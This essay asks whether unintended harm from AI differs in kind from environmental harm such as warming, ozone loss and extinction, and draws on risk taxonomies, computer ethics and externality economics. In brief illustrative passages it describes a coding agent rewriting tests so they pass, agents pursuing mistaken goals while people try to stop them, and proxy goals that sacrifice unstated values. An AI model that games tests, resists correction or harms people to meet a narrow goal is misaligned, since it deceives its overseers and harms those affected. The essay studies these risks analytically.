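# Whether the unintended consequences of AI differ in kind from the environmental harm humans already cause

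## Large side effects people already cause, and what is feared from AI

Environmental side effects are unintended changes to the air, the land or living things caused by human activity. Global warming, the thinning of the ozone layer and the extinction of species are among the largest. People burned coal to heat houses and drive mills, and doing so also warmed the planet. In the encyclopedia article *Unintended Consequences*, Averill cites the geophysicist Henry Pollack's term for such cases, "inadvertent experiments", with the ozone hole and climate change as his classic examples.

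Many researchers now think artificial intelligence (AI) could also cause great harm that nobody intends. Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, describes both as changes people are making to their own surroundings with "unfathomable, unintended, and unanticipated consequences". Whether the comparison is sound depends on the details of both, and the details of environmental harm are much better known.

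### Greenhouse gases

Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide (CO2), methane and nitrous oxide absorb some of that radiation and send part of it back down. With more of these gases in the air, the planet loses less heat than it gains from the sun until it has warmed enough to restore the balance. The gap between heat gained and heat lost has more than doubled since 1976–1995, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update that follows the methods of the UN's climate panel.

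Before industrialization, the air held about 278 parts of CO2 per million, according to the Met Office's *Rising greenhouse gas concentrations lead to ice loss and drying soils*. The World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) puts the 2025 average at 426.8 parts per million. Forster and colleagues, who use measurements from the US agency NOAA, put it at 425.6. Either figure is about 53% above the pre-industrial level. The increase is also getting faster. The level rose by 0.8 parts per million a year in the 1960s and by 2.4 a year in 2011–2020, according to Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026), and by 2.8 from 2024 to 2025. These increases would be roughly twice as large if land ecosystems and oceans did not absorb about half of the CO2 that people emit.

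Total greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were 56.8 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, give or take 5.5 billion. This unit counts each gas as the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect over a century. Fossil fuels accounted for about 73% of the total. Most of the rest came from cleared land, farming, cement, waste and fluorinated gases, so even a complete switch to clean energy would leave some emissions.

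Forster and colleagues estimate that people had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C by 2025, compared with 1850–1900, and that this warming is growing by 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate it will reach 1.5 °C, the more ambitious of the two limits in the Paris climate agreement, in about five years. WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) reports a slightly higher measured temperature for 2025, 1.43 ± 0.13 °C above the same baseline. Measured temperatures include natural year-to-year swings, which the 1.37 °C estimate excludes.

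Forster and colleagues attribute the current rate of warming to record emissions and cleaner air. Burning fuel releases fine particles that reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming. This cooling effect has weakened as countries have cut the particles, largely to protect people's lungs. Warming also causes further emissions. Forster and colleagues cite an estimate that wetlands gave off 6 to 7 million tonnes more methane a year in the 2010s than in the decade before, mostly because of higher temperatures. The emissions total above excludes that methane because no person or company released it.

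### The ozone layer

A thin layer of ozone in the stratosphere, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and damages crops. The main threat to this layer came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists introduced around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. CFCs are neither poisonous nor flammable because they hardly react with anything. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and air conditioners.

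The same stability made CFCs dangerous. Nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they last long enough for air currents to carry them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. In the simplest reaction cycle, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom and can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. The damage is worst over Antarctica. There, a ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air, and clouds form in it whose particles help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone (NOAA, 2026).

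Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone. British scientists in Antarctica reported the ozone hole in 1985, and countries then agreed by treaty to phase out the chemicals. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by roughly a third relative to the levels before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited there.

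It is hard to judge that trend from a single year. Axios reported in *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) that the 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects recovery later this century. The hole would have been even larger if the chemicals had stayed at their peak level of 2000.

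The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, and its drafters assumed that only 0.5% of that material would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that industrial emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. In *Repair delayed* (2026), the Indian magazine Down To Earth reports research suggesting that the delay could be up to a decade, with space debris as a further cause.

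### Extinction

People have raised the rate of extinction above its natural level. In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews the science of biodiversity, estimated that the rate was at least tens to hundreds of times the average over the past ten million years. It counted at least 680 vertebrate species lost since 1500 and estimated that about a million animal and plant species face extinction, many within decades. The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature gives a narrower count, based on assessments of individual species. By October 2025, the list covered about 172,600 species and classed about 48,600 as threatened. Most known species have not been assessed, and those that have are not a random sample.

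On land, the biggest cause of species loss is change in land use, above all clearing for crops and livestock. A smaller area supports fewer species, and ecologists often describe this with the formula S = cA^z, where S is the number of species, A is the area, and c and z are constants fitted to the region. With z at 0.25, a common value, destroying 90% of a forest leaves 0.1^0.25 of its species, or about 56%. The other 44% may not vanish at once, because small, isolated populations can survive for generations before a bad winter or a disease kills them off. The formula's use in forecasting is disputed. He and Hubbell argued in *Nature* in 2011 that it always overestimates extinctions from habitat loss, because the area that must be lost to remove a species' last member is larger than the area that must be surveyed to find its first. They did not dispute that clearing land causes extinctions.

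Hunting does harm more directly, by killing animals faster than they breed. European naturalists first described Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, in 1741. Fur hunters who stopped in the North Pacific killed it for meat and had wiped it out by about 1768. The passenger pigeon numbered in the billions in the early nineteenth century, but commercial hunters and loggers reduced it to a single captive bird, which died in Cincinnati in 1914. These extinctions are permanent, whereas the ozone layer is expected to recover.

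### What "powerful AI" means in late 2026

The systems at issue are mostly general-purpose ones built on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce text, computer code and other output. Because developers train these models rather than write their behavior line by line, a programmer can't trace misbehavior to a faulty line of code, the way one in principle can with ordinary software.

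Training starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network guesses the next fragment of a passage, a formula scores how wrong the guess was, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. Then they give the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. Developers choose the data, the scoring and the tests, but they don't specify what the finished model will do in a particular situation, and they find out largely by trying it.

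An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Its model produces an action, such as a search or a command to a computer. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then produces the next action. As of late 2026, the best agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The person who assigned the job may look only at the instruction and the result, leaving hundreds of actions in between that no one has read.

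Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers and users want, and misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what those people want. A system can pursue something in this sense without having feelings or wishes, as a thermostat does when it keeps steering a room towards 20 degrees. Developers use human ratings, written principles and automatic monitors to bring a model's behaviour into line. These methods work most of the time, but a developer cannot yet show that they have worked.

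### Three ways AI can do unintended harm

The most discussed danger is that an AI system does something its makers did not want. In a small example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. The larger fear is that far more capable agents, with access to money, computer networks or laboratories, will keep pursuing a mistaken goal while people try to stop them. Some researchers think this could lead to human extinction.

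Harm can also occur when every system works as its maker intended. Suppose most large employers in a region buy the same software to screen job applicants, and it is more accurate than the staff it replaces. An applicant whom one firm wrongly rejected could once try another, but now every firm that uses the software repeats the mistake. No employer chose that outcome, and none can see it from its own records. Researchers call such dangers structural risks, which arise from the incentives and interactions among many actors. On a larger scale, they worry that rivalry between companies or governments could push each to hand over decisions to AI sooner than any of them would like.

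Building and running AI systems also has ordinary environmental side effects. The International Energy Agency, in its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected about 945 by 2030, with AI as the main reason for the growth. It put the CO2 from generating that electricity at around 180 million tonnes a year, a little under half a percent of the 38.6 billion tonnes that Forster and colleagues count from fossil fuels and industry in 2024. It also estimated that data centres used about 560 billion litres of water a year, including water used in generating the power. Data centres also handle video, email and banking, so AI accounts for only part of these totals. A single request uses very little. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model took 0.24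 watt-hours and about five drops of water, excluding training. An agent that works for hours can use as much as a great many such requests. A large data centre can also strain the grid or water supply of one district while adding very little to world totals.

### Two answers

This last harm differs from other industrial pollution only in its source, and nobody seriously disputes this. The disagreement is about misaligned systems and, to a lesser degree, structural risk.

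One view is that the harm feared from AI differs from pollution in kind, not just in amount or speed. Carbon dioxide and chlorine have no goals and do not adjust to what people do about them, whereas an AI agent chooses actions for their results and might choose some that defeat attempts at correction.

The other answer is that AI differs mainly in speed and power. People are again making something for its benefits, under competition and with little knowledge of what it will do, and much of the harm falls on others. On this view, an AI system's goals are one more way this happens, as the chemistry of chlorine was, but the damage could be greater and there might be less time to respond.

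## What "unintended" and "different in kind" mean

Both answers assume that the harm would be unintended, but they disagree about whether it would differ in kind from pollution. Neither "unintended" nor "different in kind" has a settled meaning. People call a side effect unintended whether it surprised everyone or was expected and accepted from the start, and they call things different in kind without saying what would count against the claim.

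### Why people fail to foresee the harm they cause

The sociologist Robert K. Merton set out the main reasons people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. The most obvious is ignorance. For example, the chemists who developed CFCs as refrigerants checked whether they were poisonous or flammable. They had no reason to check for ozone loss, because Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone only in 1930, and it didn't involve chlorine. Merton added that some ignorance is reasonable, since finding things out takes time and energy that people need for other purposes.

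People also make errors about facts they could have known. In Merton's typical case, people repeat an action out of habit because it worked before, even though conditions have changed. A developer would make this mistake by assuming that an AI system that behaved well in tests will also behave well in a job unlike those tests.

Sometimes people want an immediate result so much that they don't consider the later consequences. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest". The fur hunters who ate Steller's sea cow wanted meat for the voyage and had no immediate reason to count the remaining animals. A sense of duty can have the same effect. Merton's example was the Protestants who worked hard and lived plainly because their religion required it. Their growing wealth then weakened their habit of living plainly.

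Merton's last source of unintended consequences is public prediction. People who read a forecast may act in ways that make it fail. Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer, and in Merton's account this helped to spur the labour movement, which slowed that decline. Early forecasts of ozone loss worked similarly, because governments responded to them. A warning about AI that people heeded in time would also look mistaken afterwards.

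Calling a harm unanticipated does not by itself excuse anyone. The people who caused it may have known too little to foresee it, or they may have been able to foresee it but failed to look because of haste or duty.

### Harm that people expect and do not want

Merton's 1936 article dealt only with unanticipated consequences. In later work he used "unintended" as if it meant the same thing, and many social scientists still do. But people can expect a consequence without intending it, as a doctor who prescribes chemotherapy expects the patient's hair to fall out. Governments also accept harms they foresee. Under China's one-child policy, many couples who wanted a son made sure their one child was a boy, and 118 boys were born for every 100 girls by 2010. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that officials foresaw the danger to girls, went ahead anyway, and kept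 scholars from discussing it.

It helps to ask separately whether people aimed at an outcome and whether they anticipated it:

| | Anticipated | Not anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at** | Heat from a coal fire | (empty) |
| **Not aimed at** | Warming from coal burned today; ozone loss from CFCs sold after 1974; AI failures that developers have warned about | Warming from coal burned in 1800; ozone loss from CFCs sold in the 1930s; AI failures that nobody has thought of |

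The cell for intended but unanticipated results is empty because nobody can intend a result they have never thought of. "Anticipated" must therefore mean foreseen as possible rather than expected, since someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win but doesn't expect to.

A mill owner in 1800 could not have foreseen global warming. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6 °C. He thought this would take many centuries and later wrote that it would improve the climate, so he foresaw the effect but not the harm. By 1965 scientific advisers were warning the US president that the change could be harmful. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reported in *Science* in 2023 that, from the late 1970s on, scientists at the oil company Exxon had forecast warming of about 0.2 °C per decade, close to what followed. The warming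 caused by burning coal thus moved from one cell of the table to another as people learned more about it, though the process itself stayed the same.

It had moved only for people who knew of the research, so a harm's place in the table depends on whose knowledge we consider, and when. Foresight also didn't stop the harm. According to the UN climate panel's 2022 report, about 42% of the net CO2 that people emitted from 1850 to 2019 was emitted from 1990 onward, when every government had the science.

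People can anticipate a harm in general and still miss the form it takes. Ozone loss from CFCs became a foreseen harm in 1974, when Molina and Rowland published their warning, but scientists expected the ozone layer to thin gradually around the world. The hole over Antarctica, reported in 1985, surprised them because their models left out the reactions on cloud particles.

Releasing a powerful AI system in late 2026 is similar to selling CFCs in about 1980. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) quotes it at the start of its classification of AI risks. A signatory whose own system caused a catastrophe could not say that the possibility had never come up, although the particular failure might be one that nobody had described.

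The comparison with CFCs is loose in two ways. First, manufacturers had sold CFCs for more than forty years before anyone worked out the danger, whereas researchers have described the danger from AI before the systems they fear most exist. Second, Molina and Rowland could start from measured concentrations and known reaction rates. Researchers who study the risk of human extinction from AI have arguments, experiments and incidents on a much smaller scale, and they disagree widely about how likely extinction is. "Anticipated" can therefore describe both a near certainty, such as warming from the coal burned today, and a possibility that many experts consider remote.

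Treating "unintended" as "unexpected" affects how people count AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and sorts them partly by intent. It classes a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is an unexpected one. By that rule, the warming from coal burned today is intentional. Anyone who searches the "unintentional" entries for AI harms that resemble pollution will miss the side effects that a developer expects and accepts, which are the ones most like today's pollution.

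### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI more often sort harms by what went wrong. The common division was between accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically, for example to fake a video for political ends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this division leaves out structural risk.

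Their example is the railways of 1914. The timetables interlocked, so European governments had to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent view, this helped start a world war that few of them wanted, though historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If that view is right, the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, yet they still contributed to an enormous harm.

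Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse by imagining a change to one person. A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and a malicious user without access could not have committed the misuse. Changing any one person leaves a structural risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide. They mention climate change, segregation and war as bad outcomes that can come about without anyone wanting them.

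One event can have causes of more than one type. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the crash simply an accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

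The Uber engineers also illustrate the AI researcher David Krueger's objection to the word "accident". In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Krueger (2023) argues that the word makes a harm sound unpredictable and so excuses people who ran an obvious risk. He also objects to "misuse", because it suggests that someone intended the harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He writes that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal gain. He thinks that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change", and expects developers to release systems without considering the harm to others, as he would expect with any such unregulated technology.

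Several readers answered that "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. John Wentworth said he associates the word with an obvious risk that nobody dealt with, which is how he understands industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and later says, "I accidentally drove the car right through the front door of IKEA". He also pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. But another reader replied that road-safety specialists have been dropping the word because it suggests that no one is at fault.

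Rohin Shah replied that people called the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blamed Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Rob Bensinger wanted to keep the vaguer word for a different reason. He thought that if the term were "recklessness", researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

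The replies have the stronger case about how people ordinarily use the word "accident". But Krueger's complaint was only partly about the word, and Byrnes agreed with the rest of it, that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for AI catastrophes. In the terms of the table above, "accident" covers everything that nobody intended, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Krueger stated his objection most precisely in the discussion under the post: "A known side-effect is not an accident." We lose nothing by calling such a harm unintended but anticipated, which leaves open how much blame it deserves.

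### A classification by what the makers expected

Critch and Russell build this distinction into a decision tree. The tree starts with any society-scale harm that AI has contributed to, followed by a series of questions about the technology's creators. The search ends at the first "no".

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
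| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Type 4: willful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization (if yes, Type 6: state weaponization) |

Critch and Russell illustrate the types with short stories. In one, a chatbot for people under stress does well in trials and then becomes far more popular than its makers planned. It keeps advising users to get some distance from what troubles them, and whole groups of friends leave their jobs or colleges together (Type 2). In another, a company's automatic testing system learns to gain users by causing problems that only the company's own tools can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy (Type 4). Critch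 and Russell list pollution among the side effects that belong in Type 4.

The tree works fairly well for CFCs. In the 1930s their makers expected them to be widely used, useful and safe for the public, which is Type 3. A manufacturer that carried on unconcerned after the science was clear would be Type 4. The tree works less well for coal. The first question is about how many creators there were, and what they knew comes later. No single group is accountable for burning coal, so it is Type 1 both in 1800 and today. This puts thousands of companies that know what they are doing to the climate in the same category as thousands that had no idea.

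Type 4's name, "willful indifference", is also misleading. A developer might expect a substantial risk, spend heavily on reducing it, release the system anyway because a less careful rival was about to release its own, and then cause a disaster. The tree would put that developer in the same category as one that had spent nothing on reducing the risk.

### Whose intention counts

A misaligned AI agent might cause a harm that its makers did not want by successfully doing what it was trying to do.

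*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan by researchers at Google DeepMind, groups AI harms partly by who, if anyone, intends the harm. A blackout could belong to any of its four groups. If a hacker gets an AI system to attack the grid, that is misuse. If an agent running the grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs repair, that is a mistake. If the agent knows its developer would not want the line overloaded and does it anyway, that is misalignment. The blackout is structural if it arises among many people or systems and nobody could have prevented it by fixing just one of them.

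They group harms this way because each group calls for different precautions. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, deals well with mistakes because nothing in the system works against the tests. For misalignment, they propose treating the AI system much as a computer-security team treats an untrusted employee, by limiting its access and watching what it does.

The distinction between a mistake and misalignment depends heavily on the word "knows", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. The word covers a model with an instinctive bias from its training, and a model whose training taught it to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. Most people would call the second case a mistake if a person made it. So acting "knowingly" in this sense is not evidence of a guilty mind, and the distinction is less sharp than it looks in the blackout example.

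The makers' intention can also be unclear. Critch and Russell note that when several systems have different objectives, there may be no such thing as the creator's intent. Krueger goes further and suggests that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications. He was responding to Byrnes's example of a war in which generals on both sides tell their AI systems to win, and the fighting kills everyone. Neither side wanted that, but each had accepted some deaths among bystanders and never said how many were too many. Byrnes thinks such cases are marginal, because an AI system that seizes power and kills its makers has plainly done something they didn't intend. He is right about that case, but it is harder to tell what was intended in slower harms, where a company wanted growth and never asked itself what it would give up to get it.

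The simplest approach is to call a consequence "unintended" if people did not aim at it, and to ask separately whether an AI system did. Harm that people did not intend but their agent did is not entirely new. A clerk may embezzle from a bank that never intended it, but the clerk can be put on trial. A closer match is the rosy wolfsnail, a predator that officials released on the Pacific island of Moorea in 1977 to eat the giant African snails that were damaging crops. It hunted the island's native tree snails instead, and within about ten years almost all of them were gone. The officials did not intend this. The wolfsnail was aiming at the native snails, to whatever extent a snail can aim at anything, but nobody could hold it responsible.

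### The earlier argument about computers

Whether the wolfsnail is a good enough comparison depends on what "different in kind" requires. Any two harms are alike in some respects and different in others, so a list of differences can't show that they differ in kind. From the 1980s on, philosophers had much the same argument about whether computers raise new moral problems or old ones with new equipment.

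In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), Moor argued that computers often create a "policy vacuum" by making possible new actions that existing rules cover badly or not at all. Often the rules are lacking because people are unsure what kind of thing they are dealing with. For example, lawmakers who wanted to protect computer programs had to decide whether a program was more like a text, which copyright covers, a process, which patents cover, or an idea, which nobody can own. Stealing an office computer raises no such problem, because everyone knows what theft is.

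Moor thought computers were revolutionary because of their "logical malleability", by which he meant that people can shape a computer to do any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps. He did not think being cheap, common or fast was enough, since pencils are also cheap and common, and a faster electric can opener still only opens cans. Because computers are malleable, they spread into every institution and change what people need to ask about it. During the 1984 US presidential election, for example, television networks used computers to announce the winner while more than half the states were still voting. Moor wrote that the question had changed from how well computers count votes to what a fair election is.

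Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, made the stronger claim that some moral problems are unique to computing. He meant problems that essentially involve computers, depend on a property only computers have, and would not otherwise have arisen, at least in their present form. To test a problem, he looked for an analogous case involving another machine, from which people could carry over their moral judgement. If he found none, he counted the problem as new.

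One of Maner's cases is a hospital computer in Washington that broke down on 19 September 1989. It stored the date as the number of days since the start of 1900, in a format that could not go above 32,767, and that day was number 32,768. Maner rejected the analogy with a car's odometer, which also runs out of digits and goes back to zero, because the car's engine and brakes keep working when it does. He also argued that engineers can work out how an aeroplane will behave from the physics of thrust and lift, but no such laws govern software. Even a simple form for a name, an address and a telephone number has about 10^66 possible entries, far too many for anyone to test.

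In *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2002) reply that none of these cases is indisputably unique, and that it would be surprising if any serious moral problem belonged to one field alone. They add that a new topic does not by itself require a new kind of ethics. Abortion, for example, is a problem specific to medicine, but people may still be able to deal with it by adapting older moral theories.

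Maner's method is also difficult to use here because he accepted analogies only with other machines. If the same rule held for AI, it would exclude comparisons with the wolfsnail, the embezzling clerk and the atmosphere without examination, and AI would count as different in kind by definition.

Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, took a middle position, calling the problems new species of traditional moral issues. They always involve something familiar, such as privacy, harm or putting people at risk, or nobody would recognize them as moral problems. But they also have new features, so people go wrong if they apply the old rules mechanically. For example, the privacy people expect for email depends on whether they think of it as a letter, a postcard or a phone call, and nothing about email settles which comparison is right. She also separated what technology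 makes possible from what it only makes easier. Before computers, nobody could disrupt thousands of lives by typing alone in a room, as someone who writes a computer virus can. But computers only made it easier for a shop to keep a record of every sale, which was always possible with great trouble and expense.

Floridi and Sanders reasonably object that talk of species doesn't settle the question, because a new species can differ from its ancestors slightly or enormously. Maner and Johnson disagree mostly about how broadly to describe what computers do, and the two answers about AI differ in the same way. AI and CFCs are alike if both are described as products that people released without understanding them, but different if one is described as a gas and the other as a system that selects actions.

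### Three tests

A way out is to ask what would follow from the difference. The argument about computers suggests three tests:

1. Is the causal process new?
2. Do the usual conditions for responsibility fail?
3. Do known remedies stop working?

The test of the causal process comes from Maner's search for analogies. It needs a rule about how much detail to include, and a sensible one is to describe the process just closely enough to predict how it will respond when people intervene. In 1930 nobody had connected chlorine with the ozone layer, but releasing less chlorine reduces the damage after a delay, as with soot or sewage. For the purpose of stopping it, ozone loss was therefore an old type of process with a new chemical as its cause. Under this rule, a process would be new if earlier cases misled people about what would happen when they tried to stop it.

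The usual conditions for responsibility are, roughly, that people had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. New technology often doesn't make these conditions harder to apply. Johnson's virus writer does something that no one could have done a century ago, and is clearly to blame. The conditions can also be hard to apply to very old processes. People have burned fuel since prehistory, and it is still hard to say who is responsible for a particular heatwave.

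The test of remedies is closest to Moor's policy vacuum. Maner objected that policy vacuums are temporary, and Johnson gives examples of ones that people have filled, such as the early lack of any rule about who could read files on a shared computer. A missing rule is therefore weak evidence of a difference in kind, so the test also covers whether the remedy would fail even with a rule in place, which would be stronger evidence. CFCs do not pass this test, because governments had restricted dangerous products before and restricting CFCs worked.

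This is also where a difference of degree can turn into something more. A herd of 1,000 animals that grows by 5% a year when left alone will stay at 1,000 indefinitely if hunters kill 50 a year. If they kill 60, the herd shrinks, slowly at first and then faster as there are fewer animals to breed, and the last one dies in the thirty-seventh year. The hunters are doing the same thing, only 20% more of it, but now they drive the herd to extinction. A hunting ban in year 30 would have saved the herd, but by year 40 it is useless because there are no animals left.

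Speed can have a similar effect, and Maner uses it to answer the can opener example. In September 1986 US share prices fell sharply, and many analysts thought that computerized arbitrage had made the fall faster. Arbitrage means profiting from small gaps between two prices for nearly the same thing, in this case shares and contracts to buy them later. The sums are easy to do on paper, but by the time anyone had finished them, the prices would have moved and the gap would be gone. Traders with computers did the same sums faster, and this kind of trading could not have existed without that speed.

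Remedies have thresholds of this sort because they take time and often depend on seeing the harm first. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the Antarctic hole appeared in between. That was soon enough because ozone was disappearing slowly and the layer can recover. If the loss had taken two years, or had been permanent, the same treaty signed after the same delay would have failed. Shah and colleagues limit their plan to severe harms because people cannot wait to see such harms happen before deciding how to prevent them. That reason depends on how bad the harm is, and it would apply equally to an engineered virus or a large asteroid.

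Someone who thinks that AI is only faster and more powerful could object that this wrongly counts a big enough difference of degree as a difference in kind. The objection is right about the cause, since more of the same process is still the same process. But how much worse a harm will be and whether a ban will still work are separate questions. A harm can come from a familiar process, running faster or on a larger scale, even when the familiar ways of dealing with it have stopped working. If governments detected problems sooner and acted on them faster, the old remedies could work again for some harms, but a system that selects its actions would still differ in kind from a gas.

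## Harms that follow when a goal leaves something out

People choose to release carbon dioxide, though the gas itself chooses nothing. A power company burns coal because it makes cheap electricity, and the company's accounts leave out the resulting warming. Those who think AI harm is the same in kind as environmental harm should therefore compare a misaligned AI system to the company rather than to the carbon dioxide. Each pursues something measurable, such as profit or a score, and can damage something valuable that the measure leaves out.

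### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call the warming an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The classic treatment of the idea is *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) by the British economist Arthur Pigou, although the word came later. One of his examples was factory smoke, which made townspeople pay for extra washing, cleaning and artificial light.

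Suppose a bale of cloth earns a mill owner £10 in profit and its smoke costs the neighbours £15. He makes the bale, and the town as a whole is £5 worse off. If the smoke cost the neighbours only £3, the town would gain £7, so the problem with an externality is usually its amount rather than its existence. The owner is careful with coal and labour because he pays for them. He pays nothing for dirtying the air, so he has no financial reason to limit the smoke, even if he knows exactly what it does.

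### Variables that nobody mentioned

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who wrote *TASRA* with Critch, made a similar point about AI in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values, and that people may care about one of those. A home heating program whose only goal is a low fuel bill would leave the heating off all winter.

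Russell gave a larger example in his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC. The oceans are becoming more acidic because they absorb CO2, and in his example a future climate conference asks an AI system to reverse this. The delegates know that such requests can go wrong, so they insist on non-toxic by-products and no harm to fish. The system finds a fast-acting catalyst, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone suffocates. In fact, losing a quarter would leave people at sea level with about as much oxygen as residents of Mexico City breathe now. Russell's point still holds, because a larger reaction would suffocate people and the delegates' conditions did not protect the oxygen supply.

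Governments have made the same kind of mistake with real chemicals. After governments agreed to phase out CFCs, manufacturers gradually switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer because they contain no chlorine. But many hydrofluorocarbons cause hundreds or thousands of times as much warming as the same weight of CO2, so in 2016 countries agreed to cut them too.

Russell wrote that a system will often push the variables its goal omits to extremes, and not everyone accepts even that qualified claim. The post *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that a system would do this only if it knew its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Uncertainty probably would make a system careful, but mainly about things that affect its goal. A factory manager who is unsure whether the boiler will burst is careful with the boiler, but that doesn't keep the factory from polluting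 the river.

### When a partial goal makes things worse

People use partial goals all the time, often with good results. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when they backfire, using a model of a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine with a proxy goal, a measurable target that includes only some of those attributes. More of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

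As the simplest case, suppose a society splits 10 units of resources between two attributes, output (x) and clean air (a). Its true welfare is √x + √a, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The machine's goal includes only x.

| Output x | Clean air a | Welfare √x + √a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The machine raises welfare at first, as output goes from 2 units to 5, because the society had plenty of air and little else. Beyond 5, each unit of output reduces welfare overall, and the last one adds 0.16 and takes away 1.00. The machine's score rises at every step, so the score doesn't show where to stop.

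Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example of a website that recommends videos and posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the goal. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls. In their example, this happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers pick.

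They prove two general results. The first is that if the machine settles at some final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, if some clean air were left, for example, the machine could use a little more of it to raise output, so it would not have settled. This doesn't show that people lose overall, because the extra output might be worth the loss of clean air.

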